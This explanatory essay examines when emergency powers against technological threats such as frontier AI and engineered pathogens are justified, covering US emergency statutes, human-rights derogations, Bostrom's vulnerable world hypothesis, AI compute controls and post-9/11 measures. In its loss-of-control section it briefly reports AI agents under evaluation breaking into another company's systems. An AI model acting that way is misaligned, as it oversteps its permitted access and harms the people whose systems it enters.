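# Emergency powers against large-scale technological threats: when they are justified and what they cost in civil liberties

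## What emergency powers are and which threats are meant

An emergency power is a legal authority that lets a government temporarily respond to a crisis in ways that ordinary law forbids or slows down. Governments have used such powers against invasions, coups, terrorism, epidemics, earthquakes and financial collapse. More recently, officials and researchers have discussed using them against technologies that could kill very many people or disable a society, such as advanced AI and engineered pathogens. Some of the steps under discussion are extreme measures, meaning they would be unacceptable in normal times. Examples are detention without trial, mass surveillance and the forced shutdown of a technology. People disagree about whether a society can safely wait until a danger is plain before taking such measures, and about how much the measures would restrict civil liberties.

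Emergency powers exist to let governments act quickly. A crisis may fall outside existing statutes, and a two-chamber legislature cannot always pass a new one in time. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, describes the American powers as extra legal leeway for the president, which should last until the crisis passes or Congress has time to act. Goitein, who works at the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, sharply criticizes how presidents have used these powers, but this account of their purpose is the usual one.

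In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, American presidents often acted in emergencies without authority and risked impeachment or a personal lawsuit, and Congress decided afterwards whether to ratify what they had done (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, 2024). During the twentieth century Congress, like many other legislatures, began to pass laws granting emergency powers in advance. A modern emergency power is therefore usually a law that lies dormant until a specified condition, its trigger, is met.

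Ordinary regulation has no such trigger. A legislature or agency makes standing rules for everyone, and a reactor operator needs a licence whether or not anything has gone wrong. Police act against particular people, on suspicions that a court can examine. War powers apply in armed conflict and have their own body of law. These categories overlap. Goitein counts the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 as an emergency power, although a president may invoke it only during a declared war, an invasion or a "predatory incursion". Governments also use emergency methods without declaring an emergency. The final report of the International Law Association's committee on human rights in emergencies (2025), a review of three decades of state practice, treats these de facto emergencies as a separate category.

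### The ladder of measures

Emergency measures run from making people answer questions to locking them up. In rough order of severity:

1. Compulsory reporting obliges a firm to tell the government what it is doing. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made developers of the most powerful models report on their training runs and safety tests. The order rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, and an opinion article, The Hill's *Fabricating an artificial emergency isn't intelligent*, attacked it as an abuse of a law meant for wartime shortages.
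2. Inspection lets officials enter and look for themselves. After violence between Muslim and Christian communities in Nigeria, emergency regulations allowed the security forces to search without a warrant, according to the International Law Association.
3. Suspension takes a product out of use. In June 2026 the US government used export-control authority to take frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose kind) from the company Anthropic offline, an episode that a law firm recounts in Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026).
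4. Surveillance gathers information on people without the usual permission. In March 2022 El Salvador's legislature declared an emergency over gang violence and let the authorities intercept private communications without a judge's order.
5. Seizure transfers property to the state. After the Russian invasion of 2022, Ukraine gave notice that it could forcibly expropriate private and communal property under martial law.
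6. Detention takes away liberty itself. During the Second World War President Franklin Roosevelt interned more than 100,000 Japanese Americans.

The order is only rough, since reading a whole population's messages may do more harm than seizing one warehouse. A measure's severity is also separate from its legal form. The 2023 reporting duty and the 2026 suspension did not need a declared emergency, because the Defense Production Act and export controls are standing authorities. The International Law Association stresses that emergency measures interfere with the rights of large numbers of people even when every measure is lawful.

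### Which technologies, and why they are unlike floods and riots

Nuclear materials are the oldest case and the one governments handle best. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to produce, so a state can control most of the danger by guarding the material. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one. In this scenario, governments pay informants, raid homes, execute offenders on the spot and try to confiscate the glass, but many cities still burn. Bostrom leaves open whether any technology will prove this destructive and this easy to make.

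Synthetic biology is Bostrom's leading candidate, because a pathogen copies itself and needs no rare metal. AI may also reduce the skill needed to make one. In 2025 several AI companies released new models with heightened safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for an international scientific assessment. Specialised biological AI tools have less protection, and only 3% of the 375 surveyed had any safeguards, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the same assessment.

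AI can also enable attacks on computer systems, and criminals already use general-purpose models for this. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's readiness, adds the threat of a foreign actor stealing a powerful model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

Loss of control means an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable agents. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it declined to treat uncertainty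 about the risk as a sign of safety.

Emergency law covers large-scale threats far below Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation, which is the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. An engineered outbreak in a single country, or an attack that shut down its power grid for weeks, would clearly qualify.

Some governments already group these dangers with familiar ones. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and a Chinese standards body has adopted for AI the kind of four-stage response that the country uses for natural disasters (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). The comparison is limited because there is less past experience with AI incidents. Hydrologists can estimate future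 floods from long records, and police forces have seen many riots, but the UN Panel built its first brief around one incident.

The technology also changes while officials are still writing the plan, whereas a river behaves the same way from one edition of the flood manual to the next. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. Spencer Fane notes that in the same summer the US government missed its own deadline for a framework meant to prevent such crises.

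Anyone can see a riot, but private firms hold most of the knowledge needed to recognize an AI emergency. They build the models, run many of the tests and are often the first to notice a failure. A government may therefore have to learn from a company whether there is an emergency that justifies acting against that company. Nuclear materials are the exception among technological threats, because states built the first bombs and have restricted access to the knowledge.

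Bostrom also describes the difficulty the physicist Leo Szilard faced after conceiving the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Szilard could not persuade colleagues to keep quiet about the idea without telling them why, and telling them spread it. A government facing a dangerous discovery would have the same problem with its own citizens. It could not publish its reasons in full, so the public would have to take much of the emergency on trust.

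### Emergencies declared under statute

Among countries where a statute lets the executive declare an emergency, the United States is the most closely studied. In the 1970s, congressional investigators found that the country had been in a formal state of emergency for more than forty years. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which governs how a president declares, uses and ends emergencies, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, which grants the emergency power presidents have used most.

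The National Emergencies Act (*50 U.S.C. §§1601-1651*) lets the president activate powers granted by other laws by declaring a national emergency. The Act does not define an emergency, so the president decides what counts as one. The president must send the declaration to Congress at once, publish it, and name the specific provisions that officials will use. Goitein counts 137 available provisions, on subjects from farming to military deployment, including powers to take over communications facilities and control domestic transport. Each chamber of Congress must meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president gives notice of renewal in the ninety days before the anniversary.

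Congress can end an emergency early only by a joint resolution, which the president may veto. The original Act let Congress do it without the president, by a concurrent resolution. Congress changed the procedure after the Supreme Court held that method unconstitutional in another case. In practice, lawmakers now need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to end an emergency that a president wants to keep.

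IEEPA requires the president to find an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that has its source "in whole or substantial part outside the United States", as quoted in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the National Emergencies Act (NEA)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The president may then block transactions and freeze assets. The president may confiscate property only when the country is in armed hostilities or under foreign attack, and only if the property belongs to foreign enemies.

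These terms fit some technological threats better than others. A foreign group that had stolen a model's weights would clearly fall within them. But a dangerous model trained in California, or a pathogen made in a domestic laboratory, has no obvious foreign source, and the government would have to find a foreign link before it could use IEEPA. Presidents nonetheless use the law routinely. According to an updated count by Casey and colleagues, they had declared 77 emergencies under it by September 2025, of which 46 were still in effect. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979.

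### Derogation from human-rights treaties

A domestic statute can authorise an official to act, but it does not release the state from its treaty obligations. A state that wants to suspend some of its human-rights obligations during a public emergency must do so formally, through a derogation. Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), a UN treaty, and Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR) both allow derogations under certain conditions.

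The UN Human Rights Committee, in *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), explains the Covenant's rules for suspending rights. The situation must threaten the life of the nation, and the state must have officially proclaimed an emergency. Each measure may go no further than the situation strictly requires in duration, geographical reach and content. It may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion, or breach the state's other duties under international law. The state must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why.

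Article 15 sets much the same conditions and requires states to notify the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) gives the Court's definition of a qualifying emergency as a crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. The danger must be actual or imminent, though a state need not wait for disaster to strike. The Court gives national authorities wide discretion to decide whether such a danger exists.

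Derogation differs from the ordinary limits that many rights carry. A government may close a road or restrict a march for public safety without suspending any right. The UN Human Rights Committee considers such limits generally sufficient even in a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident. On that view, a cordon around a leaking laboratory would probably need no derogation, but holding its staff for weeks before they saw a judge would require at least that.

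No state may suspend the following rights, whatever the emergency:

| Right | ICCPR, Article 4 | ECHR, Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Life | Protected | Protected, except for deaths from lawful acts of war |
| Freedom from torture and inhuman treatment | Protected | Protected |
| Freedom from slavery and servitude | Protected | Protected |
| No punishment without a law in force at the time | Protected | Protected |
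| No imprisonment for failing to fulfil a contract | Protected | Not listed |
| Recognition as a person before the law | Protected | Not listed |
| Freedom of thought, conscience and religion | Protected | Not listed |

Personal liberty, privacy, free expression and assembly are on neither list, so most of the ladder of measures concerns rights that a state may suspend if it meets the conditions. The UN Human Rights Committee has added further limits by interpretation. It holds that no emergency can justify hostage-taking, secret detention or the loss of the presumption of innocence, and that detainees must always be able to have a court decide without delay whether their detention is lawful.

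A government that feared the release of a pathogen would want the power to close an institution overnight and detain the people who ran it. Türkiye used powers of that kind after the attempted military coup of July 2016, which the European Court of Human Rights accepted was a public emergency threatening the life of the nation. An emergency decree let police hold suspects for up to thirty days without judicial review. According to the International Law Association, the authorities closed more than 2,000 associations, trade unions, universities, private schools and other bodies and confiscated their assets. They also jailed journalists and Osman Kavala, a businessman and human-rights campaigner. When Kavala and staff of the newspaper *Cumhuriyet* took their cases to the Court, it found no factual evidence for the suspicions against them and ruled that Türkiye's derogation could not excuse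 their detention. In the cases of two other journalists, the Court added that a public emergency must not become a pretext for limiting political debate.

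## The argument for waiting until a threat is clear, and the argument against

Türkiye's treatment of its journalists is one reason people hesitate to grant such powers before they must. The wait-and-escalate argument turns that hesitation into a policy. On this view, a society should hold back extreme measures until a threat is clear and imminent, because it can adopt them then, as many countries did after 11 September 2001. The argument has four premises:

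1. The threat will show itself before it is too late.
2. A society that sees the threat can still stop it.
3. The society will then act fast and hard enough.
4. Powers taken late cost less liberty than powers taken early.

The argument concludes that we should keep ordinary law now and escalate later. Waiting works only if the first three premises, which concern safety, are all true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, waiting would succeed about half the time. The fourth premise explains why anyone would accept those odds. Whether the premises hold also depends on the technology, so a person could sensibly support waiting for some kinds of threat but not others.

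### Whether the threat will show itself in time

The main reason to expect a warning is that new technologies are usually hard to use at first. Bostrom, the best-known critic of waiting, partly agrees. He accepts that a newly discovered means of mass destruction might require special equipment and training for several years, during which only a small group, such as the staff of one type of laboratory, could use it. Small disasters may also come before large ones. The Hugging Face break-in of 2026 was a warning of this sort about AI.

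Some dangers, though, are not apparent until someone understands the science. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives the example of the Hiroshima bomb, which worked by bringing together two inert lumps of material, each small enough for one person to carry. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and spoke as an expert in explosives, said it would never go off. Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands made of magnesium grains. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide smothers ordinary ones, so nothing in their history would warn them that magnesium burns hot enough to break carbon dioxide apart and free its oxygen. Anyone who worked out the chemistry could set the planet alight with a spark and a little oxygen.

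Experts can study a danger closely and still get its size wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, because one of the bomb's two lithium isotopes, which they had assumed would contribute nothing, added to the explosion. The fallout poisoned islanders downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

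The astronomer Milan Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that researchers could map possible technologies in advance and mark the dangerous branches, because engineers develop each technology in steps that build on neighbouring ones. Such a map would make the first premise more plausible, but someone would have to start drawing it years before any particular threat appeared, so a society that only watched for threats would not have one. For now, the premise looks reasonable for technologies that fail in small ways first, but weak for a pathogen whose first release could be the catastrophe.

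### Whether a society could still stop it

People who think governments could wait until an AI threat is clear and still stop it point to the hardware AI needs. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, and a small number of factories make virtually all the best chips. A government that wanted to stop a training run would know roughly where to look and could cut off the electricity.

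Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, agrees that this is the position today and asks what could change it. If major governments came to regard further AI development as an unacceptable risk, under his plan they would ban training runs above a set amount of computing, move AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that undermined the limit, and inspect one another. Barnett identifies fifteen developments that would make the plan harder or impossible to carry out, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

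| What governments would lose | How they could lose it | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | AI chips spread too widely to track; many more factories learn to make them | Difficult |
| | Operators learn to defeat the monitoring | Yes |
| Effective limits on training | Better algorithms or new methods cut the computing needed | Almost impossible |
| | Developers train across many small sites; research restrictions fail | Difficult |
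| The absence of dangerous models | Someone trains one, releases one, or loses control of one that can spread by itself | Almost impossible |
| Political support | Society comes to depend on AI; the world splits into more rival powers | Difficult |
| | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspection; nobody enforces the rules | Yes |

Better algorithms may be the hardest of these to resist, because nobody can make researchers forget them. Estimates of how fast algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the lower rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. At the higher rate, it would take fewer than 30 in two years. Inspectors would then have to search ordinary offices instead of a few giant data centres. Barnett expects controls on computing to become unworkable at some point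 if progress does not slow.

Released models are a separate problem because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. A few chips are enough, and the weights of the leading open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A government could not recall a dangerous model that thousands of people had downloaded. Even an unreleased model would be hard to get rid of, since ordinary training leaves copies on many machines and nobody yet knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.

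The strongest objection to the wait-and-escalate argument is that it depends on officials knowing when they are running out of time, and they might not. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous further development by itself. Barnett concludes that governments may recognise such a threshold only after crossing it, and should therefore act early.

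The reversibility ratings are the judgements of one researcher, Barnett, who applies a demanding standard. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose researchers have designed plans for a worldwide halt to dangerous AI. Barnett grants that the analysis matters less to governments that would accept much lower assurance, for example by relying on legal liability. Long after losing the ability to stop everyone, a state might also still be able to suspend one company's product, as the United States did with Anthropic's in June 2026. That power would not help against a model that anyone could download.

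Similar reasoning applies to biological threats, with less room for error. Bostrom describes a case in which five semi-skilled people could spend a year making an agent that would kill billions from a single release. The police would have that year to find them. After the release, a government could only try to limit the spread.

### Whether it would act fast and hard enough

Fear can produce political will quickly. Bostrom expects that if a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. Political will is more doubtful when a threat has not yet killed anyone, or when measures need the agreement of other countries.

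Bostrom's main evidence here is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that an accident or a crisis could start a nuclear war at any time. Scrapping most of the weapons would have reduced the risk and, by Bostrom's estimate, saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of negotiation produced only limited disarmament. An optimist could reply that the danger was never great enough to force an agreement. Bostrom grants that this may be true but calls it shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilisation. Each side also thought its own bombs protected it, while few governments would expect protection from an uncontrollable plague. The comparison is better evidence of how slowly countries bargain with each other than of what one frightened government would do at home.

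A single government can pass a law in days but may lack the means to enforce it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a wait-and-escalate plan called "Last-minute Wake-up". World leaders do little until AI is very advanced and has done substantial harm. They then respond to the immediate emergency and set up worldwide monitoring of AI computing. Some tools for this already exist, such as inspections of data centres and records of chip shipments. Others had no working prototype at the time of the assessment, including hardware that would securely report a chip's location or restrict what it computed.

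Without those tools, a government that needed to act quickly would have to use blunter ones. Barnett suggests that states unable to trust their monitoring might switch off or disconnect their AI chips altogether and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This would be fast and perhaps forceful enough, but it would also shut down harmless services that people relied on, which would give leaders a reason to delay.

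### Whether late powers cost less liberty

For someone who cares mainly about civil liberties, the most attractive reason to wait is that early powers restrict people from the first day, even if the threat never arrives. Early powers are also likely to be vague, because officials do not yet know whom or what they are looking for. Once a threat is clear, a government can target a particular laboratory or company.

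Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, give a deeper reason for waiting, drawn from the study of how governments come to treat problems as security matters. They distinguish a threat, which looms and would directly cause harm, from a risk, which is a set of conditions that might make some future harm possible. Security measures aimed at risks can spread almost without limit, because there are always more conditions to control. They also empower whoever decides what the danger is and who needs protecting.

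Barnett and colleagues argue against waiting because regulating dangerous AI after its release would take "much more invasive measures", if it were possible at all. Before anyone has trained such a model, inspectors need to watch a limited number of very large computing sites. Afterwards, they may need to watch anybody with a capable computer, and Barnett and colleagues list limits on the sale of personal computers among the possible steps. Bostrom similarly suggests that a well-meant state surveillance project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic.

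A defender of waiting can answer that the harsher measures are imposed only if the threat arrives. If the chance of that is less than one in ten, a late measure ten times as intrusive as an early one still restricts liberty less on average. This answer is good when the early measure is surveillance of the whole population, but poor when it is a register of industrial chips, which hardly restricts most citizens, provided that officials do not later extend it to other purposes.

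### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom begins his argument against waiting by comparing human creativity to drawing balls from an urn, where each ball is an invention. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and their only strategy has been to hope that the urn contains no black ones. Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, in which people can make nuclear bombs at home, shows what drawing a black ball might be like.

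According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world has sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition, which is the present state of the world, has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns. Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

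Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and that no punishment would deter them. In a country of 300 million, that would be more than 300 people. If each of them could destroy a city, it would matter little that nearly everyone else was harmless.

There are four ways to reduce the danger in principle: restrict technology, change people's motives, police far more effectively, or govern the whole world more effectively. Bostrom favours slowing dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones, but doubts that this is enough where destruction stays easier than defence. Changing motives looks even less promising. Halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the danger by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether it would take a thousand people using a new weapon to ruin civilisation or just one.

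That leaves policing and world government. For weapons that individuals could make, Bostrom thinks states would need to watch citizens closely enough to catch anyone who started preparing an attack. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings live, and an officer who sees something suspicious can send the police or a drone. The system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. Surveillance would do much less to restrain two states that each feared the other would strike first, and Bostrom thinks stronger domestic control might make wars between states worse.

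Such a system conflicts with wait-and-escalate because it would take many years to build, while the government might have only hours or days of warning. A biology laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how to turn it into a weapon. If the system did not already exist, the government could not build it in time.

Readers often take Bostrom to be recommending the Panopticon, so it is worth separating what the paper claims from what it does not:

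- It does not claim that the hypothesis is true, only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.
- It does claim that a general defence against every black ball that individuals could use would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, and that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the invention did.
- It does not claim that anyone should build this system, all things considered. The hypothesis supplies one reason in favour, as strong as the hypothesis is probable, and Bostrom sets aside most of the reasons against without calling them weak.
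- It suggests that anyone acting on the argument might start with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in certain laboratories and better tracking of key materials.

Bostrom also considers building the system but leaving it mostly unused. He warns that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which would create a risk of oppression even if nobody intended to use the system that way, but he thinks the risk might be worth taking.

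### What the critics reply

In the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a response to an early version of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson doubted a claim then common in the technology industry, that small groups were becoming steadily more destructive. Hanson had never seen a data series that showed this. The post also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had found no strong trend in the damage small actors do. On one index, an assault rifle and a nuclear bomb were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

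This is good evidence against a gradual increase in vulnerability, but weaker evidence about a black ball, which would break suddenly from any earlier trend. It also predates the AI models of 2025 that led their makers to tighten safeguards against biological weapons.

Hanson's other objection is stronger. Lawyers say that "bad cases make bad law", and policy built around extreme scenarios may go wrong in the same way, especially since such scenarios can be used to argue for more government, as with a homemade plague, or for less, as with a permanent world tyranny. Bostrom concedes that political progress might end for good if a harmful ideology captured a world government. There is no track record from which to estimate the probability of either the plague or the tyranny.

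Ćirković worries that surveillance and intrusive policing could slide towards totalitarianism and radicalise more people, which would seem to justify more policing. The main illustration is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* whose suffering in China's Cultural Revolution leads her to invite an alien invasion, but a novel is weak evidence for a political mechanism. Bostrom's own reasoning also limits how much the effect could matter. If halving the number of would-be destroyers lowers the danger only a little, doubling it should raise the danger only a little. Ćirković nevertheless defends Bostrom against other critics, pointing out that the proposed measures grow with the size of the threat.

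Hobson and Corry are among the critics Ćirković has in mind. They present Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic sign so far that uncritical talk of security leads to surveillance of the whole planet. They leave out that Bostrom declines to recommend such surveillance all things considered. Their question about who would define the danger still applies, however, because someone would have to decide when to use even a system that nobody had fully endorsed.

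Nielsen offers a rival view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to acquire capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even with today's weak policing and weak global government. He implicitly believed this for most of his life and supported pursuing science aggressively, banning only plainly harmful uses. He now takes the vulnerable world seriously enough to doubt that science can be pursued this way forever. Many positions lie between the two, and nothing known today settles which is right. Someone close to the friendly view has little reason to prepare for escalation, while someone close to the vulnerable view may think waiting is reckless.

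### Building the capacity now and locking its use

A third policy, between waiting and ruling by emergency, is to start building the means to act now but forbid their use until a trigger is met. Most of Barnett's recommendations fit this policy. Governments would track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, require companies to report what their models can do, and talk to rival states, all without halting anything.

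*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) offers governments a way to choose which capabilities to build for AI crises. Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and prepare for those at the top, which works badly when the forecast is wrong. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for a virus that spread through people without symptoms, as COVID-19 did. Mengesha and colleagues start instead from what a government must be able to do. They list 65 capabilities, each an action applied to a target, such as containing a deployed model. They test capabilities against varied scenarios covering loss of control, concentration of power, and AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. For each pairing of capability and scenario, they ask whether the capability would help, whether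 a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score the capability's effectiveness and side effects.

In a pilot, the team rated 13 capabilities and judged that a government generally could not improvise 12 of them. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 at once, so having only some might be no better than having none. Biological and cyber attacks looked more manageable, because existing institutions could already do part of the work. If these findings are right, they seriously weaken the premise that society will act fast enough. However, the team rated only a fifth of its list, with at most two ratings for each capability, and says it holds the results only tentatively.

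Opponents of the middle position object that the capacity is itself a danger, whatever the legal limits on its use. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and that surveillance is also expanding outside authoritarian states. A ruler who wanted to watch everybody used to need many people willing to help, which was a partial safeguard. A standby system run by software would remove that obstacle for whoever next took office.

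The strength of the objection depends on what a government builds. One test is what a hostile successor could do with the capacity on its first day. A register of large computer clusters would be of little use for finding dissidents, but a network of body-worn cameras would be ideal. Under most of the decision rules that Mengesha and colleagues tried, the highest-ranked capabilities were mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, which threaten liberty far less than cameras do.

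However, the capabilities that are hardest to abuse are not always the ones that can end a crisis. By the team's count, mobilising institutions could stop the chain of events in 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed model could do so in 32%. A government that built only capabilities that could never be abused might be well coordinated but unable to stop a crisis. The concentration-of-power scenarios add a further difficulty, because the government that holds the emergency powers could itself be the threat.

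Safeguards built into a surveillance system might reduce the risk. Bostrom suggests designing a system that runs only if several independent parties consent and that shows each official only the information needed for a decision. Nielsen has sketched a related idea under the name "provably beneficial surveillance". Such designs could stop a rogue official or a small conspiracy. They would be weaker against a frightened majority, because the public anger that makes escalation possible would also put pressure on every party to consent.

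A government that prepares emergency measures in advance and holds them in reserve also needs a rule for when to use them. Mengesha and colleagues deliberately specify no such triggers; their method covers only what a government should hold. Preparing early shortens the delay after a decision to act, but officials must still recognise when to make that decision, and they could miss the moment or believe it has come when it has not.

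## Counterterrorism powers after 11 September 2001

The measures governments adopted after 11 September 2001 are the usual evidence that a frightened society can escalate quickly. Al-Qaeda's hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people that morning. The United States declared an emergency within three days, and Congress authorised a war within a week. Before Christmas, Britain passed a law that let ministers detain foreign suspects indefinitely. France declared a state of emergency on the night of 13 November 2015, after gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris.

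| Measure | Start | Time after the attack | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| US national emergency (Proclamation 7463) | 14 September 2001 | 3 days | Presidents renew it every year |
| US Authorization for Use of Military Force | 18 September 2001 | 7 days | No end date |
| Bulk collection of US phone records | October 2001 | About 3 weeks | November 2015 |
| USA PATRIOT Act | 26 October 2001 | 45 days | Mostly permanent; two powers lapsed in March 2020 |
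| British detention of foreign suspects | 14 December 2001 | 94 days | March 2005 |
| Military detention at Guantánamo Bay | 11 January 2002 | 122 days | Still held 15 men in January 2025 |
| French state of emergency | 14 November 2015 | Hours | 1 November 2017 |

Much of the speed of these measures came from work that officials had done years earlier. The two quickest relied on existing laws. The American proclamation used the National Emergencies Act of 1976, and the French decree used a 1955 statute that parliament had written for the war in Algeria. Even the PATRIOT Act included some surveillance powers that the Justice Department had requested from Congress in the 1990s.

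### The emergency proclamation and the war

In *Proclamation 7463*, President Bush (2001) declared that a national emergency had existed since 11 September because of the attacks and "the continuing and immediate threat of further attacks on the United States". He invoked only a few military powers out of the many that an emergency makes available, chiefly the power to call up as many as a million reservists at a time, for up to two years each, without their consent. Hundreds of thousands of reservists served in the years that followed, but the proclamation itself did not restrict civilians' liberties.

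The national emergency declared after the 11 September attacks has never ended. The Federal Register's 2025 renewal notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (2025), gives the reason as "the terrorist threat continues". President Trump renewed the emergency again in September 2026, five years after American troops left Afghanistan. This was the twenty-fifth consecutive annual renewal, as Zhang reported in *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row* (2026).

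Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force on 14 September 2001 with one vote against, and President Bush signed it four days later. It lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those who planned or aided the attacks and those who harboured them, and it leaves the president to decide who they are. Under it, American forces and their Afghan allies overthrew the Taliban government in about three months, and American commandos killed Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, in 2011.

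Later presidents stretched the authorisation to cover groups that had not existed in 2001, including Islamic State, and relied on it for operations in more than a dozen countries. The Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. Zhang cites research that puts the military cost of the post-9/11 wars at at least $8 trillion. Congress repealed its two authorisations for war against Iraq in December 2025 but left the 2001 one in place.

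### The USA PATRIOT Act

The Bush administration sent Congress a draft of the USA PATRIOT Act about a week after the attacks. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a more restrained version, but the House leadership replaced it overnight with a text closer to what the administration wanted. Anthrax letters had closed some congressional offices, and many members had little time to read the final bill, which passed the House 357 to 66 on 24 October and the Senate 98 to 1 the next day.

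The USA PATRIOT Act was ordinary legislation, so its powers did not depend on a declared emergency. It let investigators follow a suspect from one phone to the next under a single court order, search a home and tell the owner only afterwards, and demand a wider range of business records. It also removed legal barriers that had discouraged intelligence officers and criminal investigators from sharing information with each other. Defenders often call this change the most useful, and it is among the least intrusive.

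Some of the powers were soon used well beyond terrorism. By 2013 federal courts were reporting more than 11,000 requests a year for delayed-notice searches, of which only about one in two hundred concerned terrorism and most concerned drugs. The FBI also issued far more national security letters, which it uses to demand customer records from firms without a judge's approval. The Justice Department's inspector general counted about 8,500 requests in 2000 and more than 56,000 in 2004.

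The Act also let the attorney general hold foreign suspects for seven days before charging them or starting to deport them. Officials hardly needed this power, because immigration law already let them hold people for longer. The inspector general found that officials had detained 762 foreigners in connection with the investigation of the attacks. The FBI took 80 days on average to clear each detainee, and almost none faced a terrorism charge.

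Congress had set sixteen of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. The other two, on access to business records and on wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone, were renewed several times and lapsed in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on terms.

### Guantánamo Bay

In a military order of 13 November 2001, Bush authorised the armed forces to detain foreign terrorism suspects and try them before military commissions. The first twenty prisoners reached the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, on 11 January 2002. The government chose the site partly because its lawyers thought American courts would have no jurisdiction there. The base eventually held about 780 men. In 2004 the Supreme Court accepted that the authorisation of force allowed the military to detain fighters captured in Afghanistan,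 but ruled that prisoners at the base could challenge their detention in federal court. Congress twice tried to prevent such challenges. In June 2008, more than six years after the first arrivals, the Court held in *Boumediene v. Bush* that the Constitution guaranteed the prisoners' right to bring them.

The delay mattered because the military often did not know whom it was holding. Mark Denbeaux and colleagues at Seton Hall University analysed the Pentagon's records in 2006 and found that American forces had captured only 5% of the prisoners. Pakistan and the Northern Alliance, an Afghan militia, had handed over 86%, while the United States was offering large bounties.

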